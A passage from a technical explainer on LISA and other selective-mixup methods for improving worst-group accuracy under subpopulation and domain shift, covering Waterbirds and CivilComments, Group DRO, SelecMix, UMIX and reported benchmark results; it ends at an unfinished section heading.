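# Mixing training examples across domains and labels to improve worst-group accuracy: LISA and related methods

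## Groups, distribution shift and mixup

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "tumor" or "no tumor" to an image of tissue. Developers usually train a classifier by adjusting its parameters until it makes few mistakes, on average, over a large set of labelled examples. A classifier that is right on 97 of every 100 examples may still fail on a recognisable kind of input that is rare among them, and that kind may be common where people use the classifier.

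Some methods train the model on blends of two examples, choosing the pairs by a rule such as "same label, different source". The best known is LISA, which Yao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022). Judging whether blending helps requires knowing precisely which inputs a model fails on and which simpler remedies blending has to beat.

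### Domains, groups and shifts

Each training example consists of an input x, a label y and a domain d. The domain is the recorded source or context of the example: the hospital that supplied a tissue image, say, or the background of a photograph. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a suite of datasets for testing models under realistic changes of data, treat the training data as a mixture of domains:

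training distribution = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + qₖPₖ

Here P₁ is the distribution of examples within domain 1 and q₁ is that domain's share of the data. The test data are another mixture, with different shares. Under *subpopulation shift*, every test domain also occurs in training, but in a different proportion. Under *domain shift*, no test domain occurs in training, as when a hospital uses a model trained on scans from other hospitals. (This is Yao and colleagues' term; Koh and colleagues call it "domain generalization.") Some problems combine both shifts. For example, a model for satellite images may have to handle years later than any in its training data and regions, such as Africa, that supplied few training images.

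A *group* is a combination of a label and a domain. When one label appears mostly in one domain, the training data contain a *spurious correlation*, an association between domain and label that need not hold at test time. A model can use this correlation to classify most training examples correctly without learning the features that define the label.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Change is Hard* that subpopulation shift includes more than spurious correlation. A domain or a label may also be rare, which can lower accuracy on the rare cases even when domain and label are not correlated.

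The usual yardstick is the *worst-group error*. The 0-1 loss ℓ₀₋₁ equals 1 when the model f gives the wrong label and 0 when it gives the right one, so its expected value within a group is the model's error rate there. The worst-group error is the largest of these rates:

worst-group error = max over groups g of E[ ℓ₀₋₁(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from g

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. It does not weight groups by size, so a group with 56 members counts as much as one with 3,498.

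### Waterbirds

Those two group sizes come from Waterbirds, a dataset introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it to contain a spurious correlation of known strength by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. The label is the type of bird and the domain is the background, so the 4,795 training images fall into four groups.

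| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy of a classifier that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |

Suppose a classifier uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" whenever it detects water and "landbird" otherwise. It classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95.0%. But it misclassifies every image in two of the four groups, so its worst-group accuracy is zero.

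A classifier that always predicts "landbird" has an average accuracy of 76.8% but misclassifies every waterbird, on any background. It fails because waterbirds are scarce in the data, regardless of background. Yang and colleagues list Waterbirds as having imbalanced labels, imbalanced domains and a spurious correlation, so it is hard to tell from a Waterbirds score alone which of these problems a method has solved.

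The test set deliberately differs from the training set. Within each type of bird, half the test images have water backgrounds and half have land, so that the rare groups have enough members for a reliable measurement. The background-only classifier would be right on exactly half of these images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compute "average accuracy" by weighting each group's test accuracy by its share of the *training* data, which brings that classifier's average back to 95%. This weighting is partly why published averages for Waterbirds can look reassuring.

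Real networks do better than the caricature but are biased in the same direction. Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.0% average accuracy and 63.7% worst-group accuracy with ordinary training. In another run, with default settings, they trained the network until it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but its accuracy on the worst test group was still only 60.0%. The network had presumably memorised the exceptions instead of learning from them.

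### CivilComments

Unlike Waterbirds, which is artificial and small, CivilComments is a large dataset of real comments. Koh and colleagues adapted it from a collection of comments on online news articles, in which at least ten crowdworkers had rated each comment. The task is to classify a comment as toxic or not. The domains are eight demographic identities that a comment may mention, regardless of who wrote it: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. The worry is that a model will treat the mere mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity.

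Eight identities and two labels make 16 groups. Unlike the four groups in Waterbirds, these overlap and do not cover all the data. A comment that mentions Black Christians counts under both identities, and many comments mention none of the eight. The training set has 269,038 comments and the test set has 133,782. The test groups range from 520 comments (toxic, mentioning other religions) to 14,179 (non-toxic, mentioning women).

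Koh and colleagues split each identity by label because a model could have equal accuracy on two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing abusive comments about the other. Measured over all 16 groups, ordinary training gave 92.2% average accuracy and 56.0% accuracy in the worst group.

Spurious correlation may not explain all of that gap. Toxic comments are a minority of the data, and the model did worse on them in general. When Koh and colleagues sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, without using the identities, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2% and average accuracy fell slightly to 89.8%. They also caution that some groups may be inherently harder, for instance because annotators disagree more about comments on certain identities.

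### Ordinary training, rebalancing and Group DRO

The ordinary training in these experiments is *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. It chooses the model with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) × [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

The loss ℓ is a smooth surrogate for the 0-1 loss that also depends on the model's confidence. ERM weights every example equally, so waterbirds on land get 1.2% of the total weight in its objective.

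*Upweighting* multiplies each example's loss by a fixed weight, usually the inverse of its group's share of the data. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as about 62 landbirds on land. *Group-balanced sampling* achieves the same balance by drawing from every group equally often, so images from rare groups are repeated many times. The two names are often used for the same procedure. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, implemented upweighting by sampling each group with equal probability.

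*Subsampling* is a cruder way to balance the groups. It cuts every group down to the size of the smallest, which for Waterbirds leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images. Discarding this much data is often still worthwhile for large networks. In the experiments of *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), making an already large network larger increased worst-group error under reweighting but decreased it under subsampling. A likely reason is that, under reweighting, a big enough network can memorise the 56 repeated images and still use the background to classify the rest, whereas after subsampling the background no longer predicts the label.

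*Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimization) trains a model to minimise the largest of the groups' average training losses. Unlike upweighting, which fixes the group weights in advance, it adjusts them during training. After each step, the algorithm raises the weights of groups with high loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and uses them in the next update of the model.

Group DRO can do better on the worst group than training with fixed weights. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the Group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a loss of 1.0. On MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% for their upweighted model, 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for Group DRO.

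However, Group DRO's group weights have little effect when a network can fit all its training data, because every group's loss falls to nearly zero. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, ERM and Group DRO both scored 41.1% in the worst group under default settings. Group DRO rose to 86.7% only when a much stronger penalty on large parameters kept the network from fitting all the training data. ERM fell to 37.8% with the same penalty.

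The gain from any of these techniques over ERM depends heavily on who trained the ERM model. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of training settings for each method, and their Waterbirds results look very different from the earlier ones.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues |
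|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 85.5% |
| Group-balanced sampling | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| Subsampling to the smallest group | not tested | 89.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 87.1% |

Group DRO's lead over ERM shrinks from almost 28 points to less than two. However, Idrissi and colleagues chose ERM's settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with known groups. When they used average accuracy instead, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points across four datasets. Much of the benefit of group labels can therefore come from using them to choose settings, even for a method that never uses them in training. Yao and colleagues compare LISA with the 63.7% ERM figure, but the 85.5% figure is also relevant to judging LISA's gain.

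### Mixup

All the techniques so far leave the examples as they are and change how much each one counts. Mixup makes new examples. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, take two training examples at random and train on their weighted average, applying the same weights to the inputs and to the labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Each label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so labels can be averaged. The mixing ratio λ is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn from the distribution Beta(α, α). With α = 1, all values of λ are equally likely. As α shrinks towards 0, λ concentrates near 0 and 1, so the mixtures approach the original examples and mixup approaches ERM. Yao and colleagues draw λ from Beta(2, 2), which makes balanced mixtures more likely. About 69% of its draws fall between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 50% when α = 1.

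For example, mixup with λ = 0.7 might blend an image of a waterbird on water, labeled (0, 1), with an image of a landbird on land, labeled (1, 0). A pixel with brightness 200 in the first image and 100 in the second would have brightness 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170 in the blend. The blended image looks like a double exposure, and its label is (0.3, 0.7), meaning 30% landbird and 70% waterbird.

Zhang and colleagues designed mixup to improve average accuracy and did not consider groups. It encourages a model's predictions to change steadily, rather than erratically, between one example and another. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, mixup cut the test error of one network from 5.6% to 4.2%. Zhang and colleagues also found that blending only examples with the same label did not bring these gains. LISA often blends examples with the same label, but it also takes domains into account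 and aims to improve worst-group accuracy instead.

CutMix, a mixup variant by Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), pastes a rectangular patch of one image over the same region of another and weights each label by the area its image fills. Manifold Mixup, another variant, by Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), runs both inputs through the network up to a randomly chosen layer, then averages their internal representations and their labels. This method suits text because two sentences can't be averaged word by word, and Yao and colleagues use a version of it for CivilComments.

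Vanilla mixup, which pairs examples at random, does little to break a spurious correlation. In the example above, the blended background is 70% water and the blended label is 70% waterbird, so a model that uses only the background can still predict the label perfectly. The same is true whenever both images come from the two large groups of Waterbirds. Those groups hold 95% of the training images, so both images in a random pair come from them about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95).

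## How LISA chooses and mixes pairs

In LISA, Yao and colleagues keep mixup's formula but restrict which images it can combine. Under either of LISA's two pairing rules, every Waterbirds pair contains one image from a large group and one from a rare group, compared with fewer than one in ten random pairs.

LISA changes only the examples the model trains on. Many earlier methods instead add a penalty to the loss to discourage the model from relying on the domain. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), for instance, uses a penalty to look for a model that performs well across all domains. Yao and colleagues argue that designing a penalty that suits many kinds of data is hard, since an unsuitable one can limit what the model can learn or make training difficult.

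### The algorithm

The user first sets p_sel and the shape of the Beta distribution that supplies λ. Training then repeats these steps until the model converges:

1. Draw a mixing ratio λ from the Beta distribution.
2. Draw a batch B₁ of training examples.
3. Choose a pairing rule for the batch: intra-label LISA with probability p_sel, otherwise intra-domain LISA.
4. For each example (xᵢ, yᵢ, dᵢ) in B₁, pick a random partner (xⱼ, yⱼ, dⱼ) that satisfies the rule. The partners form a second batch, B₂.
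5. Mix each example with its partner by the ordinary mixup formulas.
6. Compute the loss on the mixtures and take one gradient step.

The two rules are:

intra-label LISA: yⱼ = yᵢ and dⱼ ≠ dᵢ

intra-domain LISA: dⱼ = dᵢ and yⱼ ≠ yᵢ

In step 4, LISA searches the whole training set for partners, which matters when a group is rare. A random batch of 16 Waterbirds images includes a waterbird on land only about one time in six, so a search within the batch would usually fail to find one.

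### One photograph under both rules

Suppose B₁ contains a photograph of a gull over water. Its domain is water, and its label is (0, 1), in the order (landbird, waterbird).

Under the intra-label rule, a waterbird on water must be paired with a waterbird on land, which leaves 56 candidates. Suppose LISA draws a pelican in a forest. With λ = 0.7, the mixed background is 70% water and 30% forest, and the label is 0.7 × (0, 1) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0, 1). With λ = 0.3, the background is mostly forest, but the label is still (0, 1). A model that relied on the background would assign a lower probability to "waterbird" as the share of forest increased, so its loss would rise.

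Under the intra-domain rule, the partner must be one of 184 images of landbirds on water, perhaps of a sparrow. The mixed background is two overlaid water scenes for any λ, but the label changes from (0.3, 0.7) when λ = 0.7 to (0.7, 0.3) when λ = 0.3. A model that relied only on the water background would make the same prediction in both cases. To do better, it has to detect how strongly each bird shows in the image.

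| Rule | Partner of the gull | λ | Background | Label (landbird, waterbird) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intra-label | Pelican in a forest | 0.7 | 70% water, 30% forest | (0, 1) |
| Intra-label | Pelican in a forest | 0.3 | 30% water, 70% forest | (0, 1) |
| Intra-domain | Sparrow over water | 0.7 | All water | (0.3, 0.7) |
| Intra-domain | Sparrow over water | 0.3 | All water | (0.7, 0.3) |

With two labels and two domains, intra-label blending makes the background independent of the label. Water's share of the background is λ if the first image has the water background and 1 − λ if the partner has it. Because Beta(2, 2) is symmetric, λ and 1 − λ have the same distribution, so water's share follows Beta(2, 2) for both waterbirds and landbirds. A model given only the background can therefore do no better than predict how common each label is.

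The same reasoning applies to intra-domain blends, with the roles of bird and background reversed. Each blend contains one waterbird and one landbird, and the waterbird's weight in the label follows Beta(2, 2) on both backgrounds. A model that uses only the background therefore can do no better than predict equal probabilities for the two birds on every blend.

This independence holds only across many batches, because all pairs in a batch share one λ. In an intra-label batch with λ = 0.7, about 95% of the waterbird blends have a mostly water background and about 95% of the landbird blends have a mostly land background, so the background still predicts the label. A batch with λ = 0.3 reverses the pattern. Yao and colleagues note that their theorems about LISA hold whether the pairs share one λ or each have their own.

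Also, the calculation is about blended images, whereas the test images are ordinary photographs. LISA trains on blends in place of the original examples, and only about 1.5% of draws from Beta(2, 2) give one image more than 95% of the weight. Experiments are needed to show whether a network that learned to ignore the background in blended images also ignores it in ordinary ones.

### Settings for each dataset

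Yao and colleagues tested LISA on nine datasets, four with subpopulation shift and five with domain shift. They chose p_sel by cross-validation.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Domain | p_sel | Mixing operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Subpopulation shift* | | | | |
| Colored MNIST (CMNIST) | Whether a handwritten digit is 0–4 or 5–9 | Red or green digit | 0.5 | Mixup |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 0.5 | Mixup |
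| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Male or female | 0.5 | CutMix |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Eight identities | 1.0 | Manifold Mixup |
| *Domain shift* | | | | |
| Camelyon17 | Tumor tissue or not | Hospital | 1.0 | CutMix |
| FMoW | One of 62 building or land uses in a satellite image | Year and region | 1.0 | CutMix |
| RxRx1 | Which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received | Experimental batch | 1.0 | CutMix |
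| Amazon | Star rating of a review | Reviewer | 1.0 | Manifold Mixup |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Setting of the photograph | 1.0 | CutMix |

The algorithm allows any p_sel between 0 and 1, but these experiments used only 0.5 and 1.0. For six of the nine datasets, p_sel was 1.0, so LISA never applied intra-domain mixing to them. Yao and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that intra-label mixing helps more when there are many domains or the spurious correlation is weak, and that intra-domain mixing helps more when the domain strongly predicts the label.

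The meaning of "blurring the domain" depends on the mixing operation. CutMix places the two domains side by side instead of overlapping them. A pasted patch may also miss its subject and show only sky or wall, which makes a label weighted by area misleading. Intra-label pairs avoid this problem because any weighting of two identical labels gives the same label. The problem remains for intra-domain pairs, which LISA used for about half of its training steps on CelebA.

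For text, Yao and colleagues suggest mixing the output of a pretrained language model such as BERT. They used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for CivilComments and Amazon.

### Batches in the subpopulation experiments

The pseudocode draws B₁ from the whole training set, so on the Waterbirds dataset only about 1.2% of the images in B₁ are waterbirds on land. In the subpopulation experiments, however, Yao and colleagues drew a separate batch from each group at every step and mixed whole batches with each other. For example, an intra-label step can combine a batch of waterbirds on water with a batch of waterbirds on land, and an intra-domain step can combine the same batch of waterbirds on water with a batch of landbirds on water.

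Each of the four Waterbirds groups then supplies a quarter of the images before mixing. LISA as tested therefore combined group-balanced sampling with selective mixup. The sampling is a substantial addition, since it alone reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

Even the sampling in the pseudocode changes the balance of the data, because it picks rare images as partners so often. Waterbirds on land make up about 12% of the images under the intra-label rule and 37% under the intra-domain rule, counting both members of each pair. In *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024) separated this effect from that of mixing by training on the selected pairs without mixing them.

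The groups in CivilComments overlap, so "a different domain" is ambiguous and needs a further convention. The command for this dataset in Yao and colleagues' released code sets the unit of mixing to "group". For CMNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, the commands set an option called `mix_ratio` to 0.5. Despite its name, this option appears to be p_sel, not the mixing ratio λ. A separate option, `mix_alpha`, controls the distribution of λ.

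### Pairing by label alone

In the domain-shift experiments on Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, Yao and colleagues departed from the pseudocode in a different way, by dropping the requirement that partners come from different domains. They report that this label-only pairing worked best, and suggest this is because labels and domains are only weakly associated in these datasets.

The main text of the LISA paper lists only those three datasets as exceptions, which implies that Amazon and MetaShift kept the full intra-label rule. The appendix, however, describes one procedure for all five domain-shift datasets: draw a batch, then draw a second batch with the same labels. The released commands also include the option `group_by_label` for all five. Label-only pairing may therefore have been used on Amazon and MetaShift as well.

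How much this matters depends on the number of domains. The Amazon training set contains reviews by 1,252 people. A random review with the same star rating almost always comes from someone else, so the two rules produce nearly the same pairs. They also produce nearly the same pairs on RxRx1. Yao and colleagues describe each of its 33 training domains as containing one image per treatment, so any other image with the same label must come from another domain.

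The difference is larger on datasets with few domains. Camelyon17 has three training hospitals. If they supplied equal numbers of images, about a third of the partners chosen by label alone would come from the same hospital as the first image. In MetaShift, the training photographs of each animal come from two settings, such as a sofa and a bed for cats. With equal numbers from each, about half the pairs would share both label and setting. Mixing those pairs is in-group mixup, which does not mix domains.

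Anyone trying to reproduce the results will find other discrepancies. The released MetaShift commands train for 300 passes through the data, but the paper lists a maximum of 100. The paper's dataset summary also swaps the domain and label for CelebA, listing hair color as the domain and gender as the label, although the model predicts hair color in both the appendix and the released command. Teney and colleagues found unexplained constants in the LISA code. They asked Yao and colleagues about them several times without resolving the question, and changed that part of the code in their own version.

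The method's name does not reliably indicate the pairing rule. Teney and colleagues point out that "intra-label LISA" requires paired examples to come from different domains in some studies but not in others. The instructions for *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of data that shift over the years, list only one setting for LISA, the parameter of the Beta distribution, and omit p_sel. Comparing two published scores for "LISA" therefore requires knowing which pairs each study mixed and whether it balanced the groups.

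### Costs and limits

Both of LISA's rules require a label and a domain for every training example, as do Group DRO and group-balanced sampling. Some domains, such as the hospital or the year of a satellite image, usually come with the data, but someone may have to inspect thousands of photographs to record their backgrounds. Label-only pairing does not need domains during training. Whichever rule is used, the trained model needs only the input, not its domain, to make a prediction.

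LISA adds little computation for images. It loads two images for each mixture, but only the mixture passes through the network. Text requires more computation because the language model must process both passages before their representations can be averaged. Tuning p_sel requires at least one more training run for each value tried.

LISA can make heavy use of a few exceptions to a spurious correlation, but the training set must also contain those exceptions for it to find suitable partners. If the Waterbirds training set had no waterbirds on land, the gull would have no intra-label partner and a landbird in a forest would have no intra-domain partner. Under a perfect correlation, with every waterbird on water and every landbird on land, neither rule could form any pairs.

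Yao and colleagues note that in some tasks, such as object detection and generative modeling, it is hard to find two examples with the same label. In object detection, the model marks the position and type of every object in an image. The label is therefore a list of boxes, and two street scenes almost never have the same list. Averaging the lists would not help, since a box halfway between a car in one image and a pedestrian in the other might surround nothing.

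A generative model learns to produce examples that resemble its training data, often without class labels that could be used to match pairs. An image generator trained on blended photos of two birds would also learn to produce blended photos, whereas a classifier can learn from them and still be useful.

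## Other pairing rules, including rules that need no domain labels

LISA needs a recorded domain for every training example, and its rules assume that two examples can share a label. Other methods relax one of these requirements. Some don't need recorded domains because they estimate from the training process which examples are *exceptions*, those that go against a spurious correlation, such as a waterbird on land. The oldest method below uses domains but ignores labels when it forms pairs.

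### Mixing across domains with any label

*Adversarial Domain Adaptation with Domain Mixup* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method that later papers call DomainMix. The method is meant for *domain adaptation*, where developers have labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from the target domain, where they will use the classifier. For example, the source images might be computer renderings of objects and the target images photographs.

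DomainMix pairs a random source image with a random target image. It cannot match their labels, because the target images have none. Each blend carries only a domain label, equal to the source image's share:

x̃ = λxₛ + (1 − λ)xₜ

domain label = λ

As in LISA, λ comes from Beta(2, 2). The classifier's loss uses only the source images. The blends train a *discriminator*, a second network that estimates how much of an image comes from the source domain. The rest of the system learns representations that a decoder can turn into images the discriminator scores as source images, which makes the representations of the two domains more similar. DomainMix also averages the representations of the paired images and adds a *triplet loss*, which requires each blend to lie closer to the image that makes up more of it. The required margin is |2λ − 1|, which is 0.8 when λ = 0.9 and zero when λ = 0.5.

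Xu and colleagues tested their method on VisDA-2017, which measures transfer from renderings to photographs of 12 kinds of object. Accuracy rose from 52.4% when training on source images alone to 75.6%, compared with 73.5% for the best earlier method. Mixing accounts for only part of such gains. In a test of transfer from Amazon images of office supplies to webcam images, accuracy was 60.6% with source images alone, 76.7% with the system without mixing or the triplet loss, and 83.9% with the full system.

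These are average accuracies on a domain whose unlabelled images were available during training. Yao and colleagues had no such images when they used DomainMix as a baseline for LISA, so they presumably adapted the method. DomainMix had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on CelebA (65.6% against 47.8%) and CivilComments (63.6% against 56.0%), but lower on Waterbirds (53.0% against 63.7%).

The make-up of Waterbirds suggests why mixing across domains is not enough there. If one image is drawn at random from those with a land background and another from those with a water background, the chance that the first shows a landbird and the second a waterbird is (3,498 / 3,554) × (1,057 / 1,241), or about 84%. Blending such a pair preserves the spurious correlation, as vanilla mixup usually does. Both of LISA's rules exclude these pairs.

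### Guessing which examples are exceptions

Three methods use guesses in place of domain labels. All three assume that a network learns spurious features before the features that define the label, because the spurious ones are easier to learn. If so, the network's behavior early in training shows which examples don't follow the spurious correlation.

*Just Mix Once*, by Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues, trains an ordinary classifier for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data) and lists the training examples it still misclassifies. It then trains a second classifier, with no extra loss term, on blends of one listed and one unlisted example with the same label. A first classifier that relied on the background would misclassify a pelican in a forest but not a gull over water, so Just Mix Once would mix the two, as intra-label LISA does.

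The listing step comes from an earlier method, Just Train Twice (JTT), which repeats the listed examples many times instead of mixing them. Giannone and colleagues found that a uniform mixing ratio did worse than JTT, so for the image datasets they drew the ratio from Beta(2, 5) in half of the epochs to favor the misclassified example. Taken literally, their formula gives that example the smaller share, 29% on average, so the code presumably applies the ratio to the other example.

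In Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022), *SelecMix*, the guess comes from an auxiliary network that trains alongside the main one. The auxiliary network turns image i into a vector zᵢ. It has its own loss, which draws together images with the same label:

pᵢₖ = exp(zᵢ·zₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ / τ)

loss = −Σᵢ (1/|Pᵢ|) Σₖ pᵢₖ^q log pᵢₖ

The inner sum in the loss runs over Pᵢ, the other images in the batch with the same label as image i. The number pᵢₖ measures how close image k is to image i compared with the rest of the batch, and τ and q are constants. Without the factor pᵢₖ^q, this would be a standard contrastive loss, which gradually gathers all images of a class. The factor gives more weight to pairs that are already close. Waterbirds over water therefore cluster early, and the loss does little to move the pelican in the forest towards them later.

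SelecMix then gives each image a partner from the same batch. In a random half of the batches, the partner is the same-label image with the *least* similar vector, and in the rest it is the different-label image with the *most* similar vector. If the vectors reflect backgrounds, the gull over water gets either a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, the same kinds of partner that LISA selects using recorded domains.

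Unlike LISA, SelecMix always gives the partner the larger share of the image and uses only the partner's label. LISA would label a blend of 30% gull and 70% sparrow, both over water, as 30% waterbird, whereas SelecMix would label it a landbird. Hwang and colleagues reason that the partner is probably an exception, and that any weight on the gull's label would reward the model for associating water with waterbirds.

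UMIX has no pairing rule. Han, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *UMIX*, mix random pairs and put the guess into the loss. They first train an ordinary classifier and record u, the fraction of epochs within a chosen window in which it misclassifies a given example. That example's weight is w = ηu + 1, where η is a constant. A second classifier then trains on blends with the loss

wᵢ λ ℓ(f(x̃), yᵢ) + wⱼ (1 − λ) ℓ(f(x̃), yⱼ)

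On Waterbirds, η was 80. An image that the first classifier never misclassified has weight 1, and an image that it misclassified half the time has weight 41. Suppose a blend is 70% landbird with weight 1 and 30% waterbird with weight 41. The landbird label then counts for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and the waterbird label for 0.3 × 41 = 12.3, so "waterbird" gets 95% of the weight in the loss. This is close to using a single label, as SelecMix does.

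Han and colleagues mix the images to keep the example weights effective in large networks, since random blends keep changing and are harder to memorise. For a family of simple models that includes linear and logistic regression, they also prove a tighter bound on the gap between training and test loss than for weighting alone. The bound is much tighter when the data vary in far fewer directions than they have features.

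### Accuracy without domain labels

Just Mix Once and UMIX share two image benchmarks with LISA. The figures below come from several papers, which explains the range for ERM.

| Method | Domain labels in training | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 63.7–72.6% | 47.2–47.8% |
| JTT | No | 86.0–86.7% | 81.1% |
| Just Mix Once | No | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| UMIX | No | 90.0% | 85.3% |
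| LISA | Yes | 89.2% | 89.3% |

Just Mix Once is slightly ahead of JTT on both datasets and level with it on MultiNLI (72.5% and 72.6%). UMIX matches LISA on Waterbirds and trails it by four points on CelebA, where UMIX's standard deviation over repeated runs was 4.1 points. On CivilComments, UMIX reached 70.1% and LISA 72.6%.

It is unclear how much mixing contributes to UMIX's scores. Han and colleagues compared UMIX with unweighted mixup, which scored only 56.2% on Waterbirds, but their ablation did not include UMIX's weights without mixing. The closest comparison is JTT, which also gives extra weight to misclassified examples and scored 86.0% in their table. Han and colleagues also tuned UMIX with an automatic search but copied many baseline scores from the LISA paper, including 63.7% for ERM. UMIX beats that ERM score by 26 points on Waterbirds, but it beats the 85.5% that Idrissi and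 colleagues obtained from well-tuned ERM by only 4.5 points.

The scores for Just Mix Once and UMIX in the table also depend on group labels in the validation set, which were used to choose settings or the final model. This requires far fewer labels than annotating the training set. When Han and colleagues chose the final model by average validation accuracy instead, UMIX's worst-group accuracy fell only to 88.9% on Waterbirds and 84.6% on CelebA.

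Hwang and colleagues tested SelecMix on datasets with rarer exceptions. Their Colored MNIST ties each of ten digits to a color, unlike the two-class version used for LISA. Corrupted CIFAR-10 ties each kind of object to a kind of image damage, such as blur. BFFHQ contains face photographs in which age, the label, is correlated with gender. The next table gives their results when only 0.5% of the training images are exceptions. The figures are "unbiased accuracy" rather than worst-group accuracy, so they are not comparable with the Waterbirds figures.

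| Method | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.7% | 23.3% | 56.2% |
| Vanilla mixup | 36.9% | 23.5% | 52.8% |
| LISA, with true colors, damage or gender | 60.9% | 32.7% | 65.2% |
| SelecMix, with the same true information | 70.6% | 37.0% | 75.0% |
| SelecMix, with its own guess | 70.5% | 38.1% | 71.6% |

When both methods had the true information, SelecMix beat LISA on all three datasets. The pairing rules were then essentially the same, so SelecMix's advantage probably comes from always making blends that look mostly like the exception and carry its label. The advantage shrinks as exceptions become more common. On Colored MNIST, it fell from almost ten points with 0.5% exceptions to 1.5 points with 5%.

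When SelecMix's two rules were each used alone with the method's own guess, the different-label rule did better on Colored MNIST (71.2% against 58.5%) and BFFHQ (70.3% against 66.2%), while the same-label rule did better on Corrupted CIFAR-10 (37.2% against 35.2%).

### When the guess is wrong

The guesses are often poor, but the methods work surprisingly well despite this. Waterbirds has 240 training images in its two rare groups. In one test of Just Mix Once, the first classifier misclassified 268 training images after 40 epochs, and only 115 of them came from the rare groups. It therefore missed more than half of the rare-group images, and most of the images it misclassified came from the common groups. Worst-group accuracy still reached 83.0%, although Giannone and colleagues chose the final model without group labels.

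A worse list lowered worst-group accuracy to 72.9%, about the same as ERM's. After 20 epochs, this list had 397 images, 107 of them from the rare groups. Average accuracy was 92.3%, only slightly below the 93.6% for the better list, so a developer with no group labels would have had little warning of the drop in worst-group accuracy.

When Giannone and colleagues gave Just Mix Once the true list of exceptions, its accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 86.1%, no better than the 87.5% it reached with a guessed list. With two labels and two backgrounds, the true list gives exactly the same pairs as intra-label LISA. JTT's accuracy fell to 75.9% with the true list, probably because it repeated the rare images too often. The list still matters, because mixing random same-label pairs did much worse than Just Mix Once on the worst group.

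SelecMix shows a similar tolerance. True labels for color or damage added almost nothing to its accuracy, and true gender labels added 3.4 points on BFFHQ. Yet its auxiliary network had learned little about gender. A simple classifier that Hwang and colleagues trained to predict gender from the network's vectors was right only 59.1% of the time. SelecMix still beat ERM by 15 points on that dataset. Either its rule works even when many pairs are mistaken, or part of the gain has another source. That source may be an effect Teney and colleagues identified, in which selecting pairs changes how often each kind of example appears.

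The greater danger is that the underlying assumption is false. If birds were easier to learn than backgrounds, the auxiliary network would group the photographs by bird, and SelecMix would favor partners that look unusual for their type. The background might be the more dependable clue for those birds, so training on them could strengthen the bias. Hwang and colleagues warn that SelecMix could worsen robustness in such cases and that it is unclear how to recognize them in advance. Their datasets satisfy the assumption by construction.

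Wrong labels are also a problem, because a mislabelled image looks like an exception. On Waterbirds, if the first classifier's prediction differed from an image's wrong label in every epoch, UMIX would give that image 81 times the normal weight. Han and colleagues list this as an open problem. SelecMix lost accuracy when Hwang and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels, but it was still more accurate than the methods they compared it with.

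Groups guessed by one network may also suit that network better than the one that uses them. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods that infer groups from a separate model on these grounds, and instead guesses the groups from the network in training. It measures how much closer each example lies to the average of its own class than to that of the nearest other class, then splits the data at the median of this margin. It penalises the network for relying on patterns that differ between the two halves, without mixing examples, then refits the last layer on validation data with group labels. Its average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, against 83.9% for the best competitor with the same access to group labels.

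A pairing rule could use ProME's margin signal, but probably not its split of the training set into halves. Half of the Waterbirds training set is about 2,400 images, so even if all 240 exceptions fell in the low-margin half, they would make up only a tenth of it.

### Numeric labels

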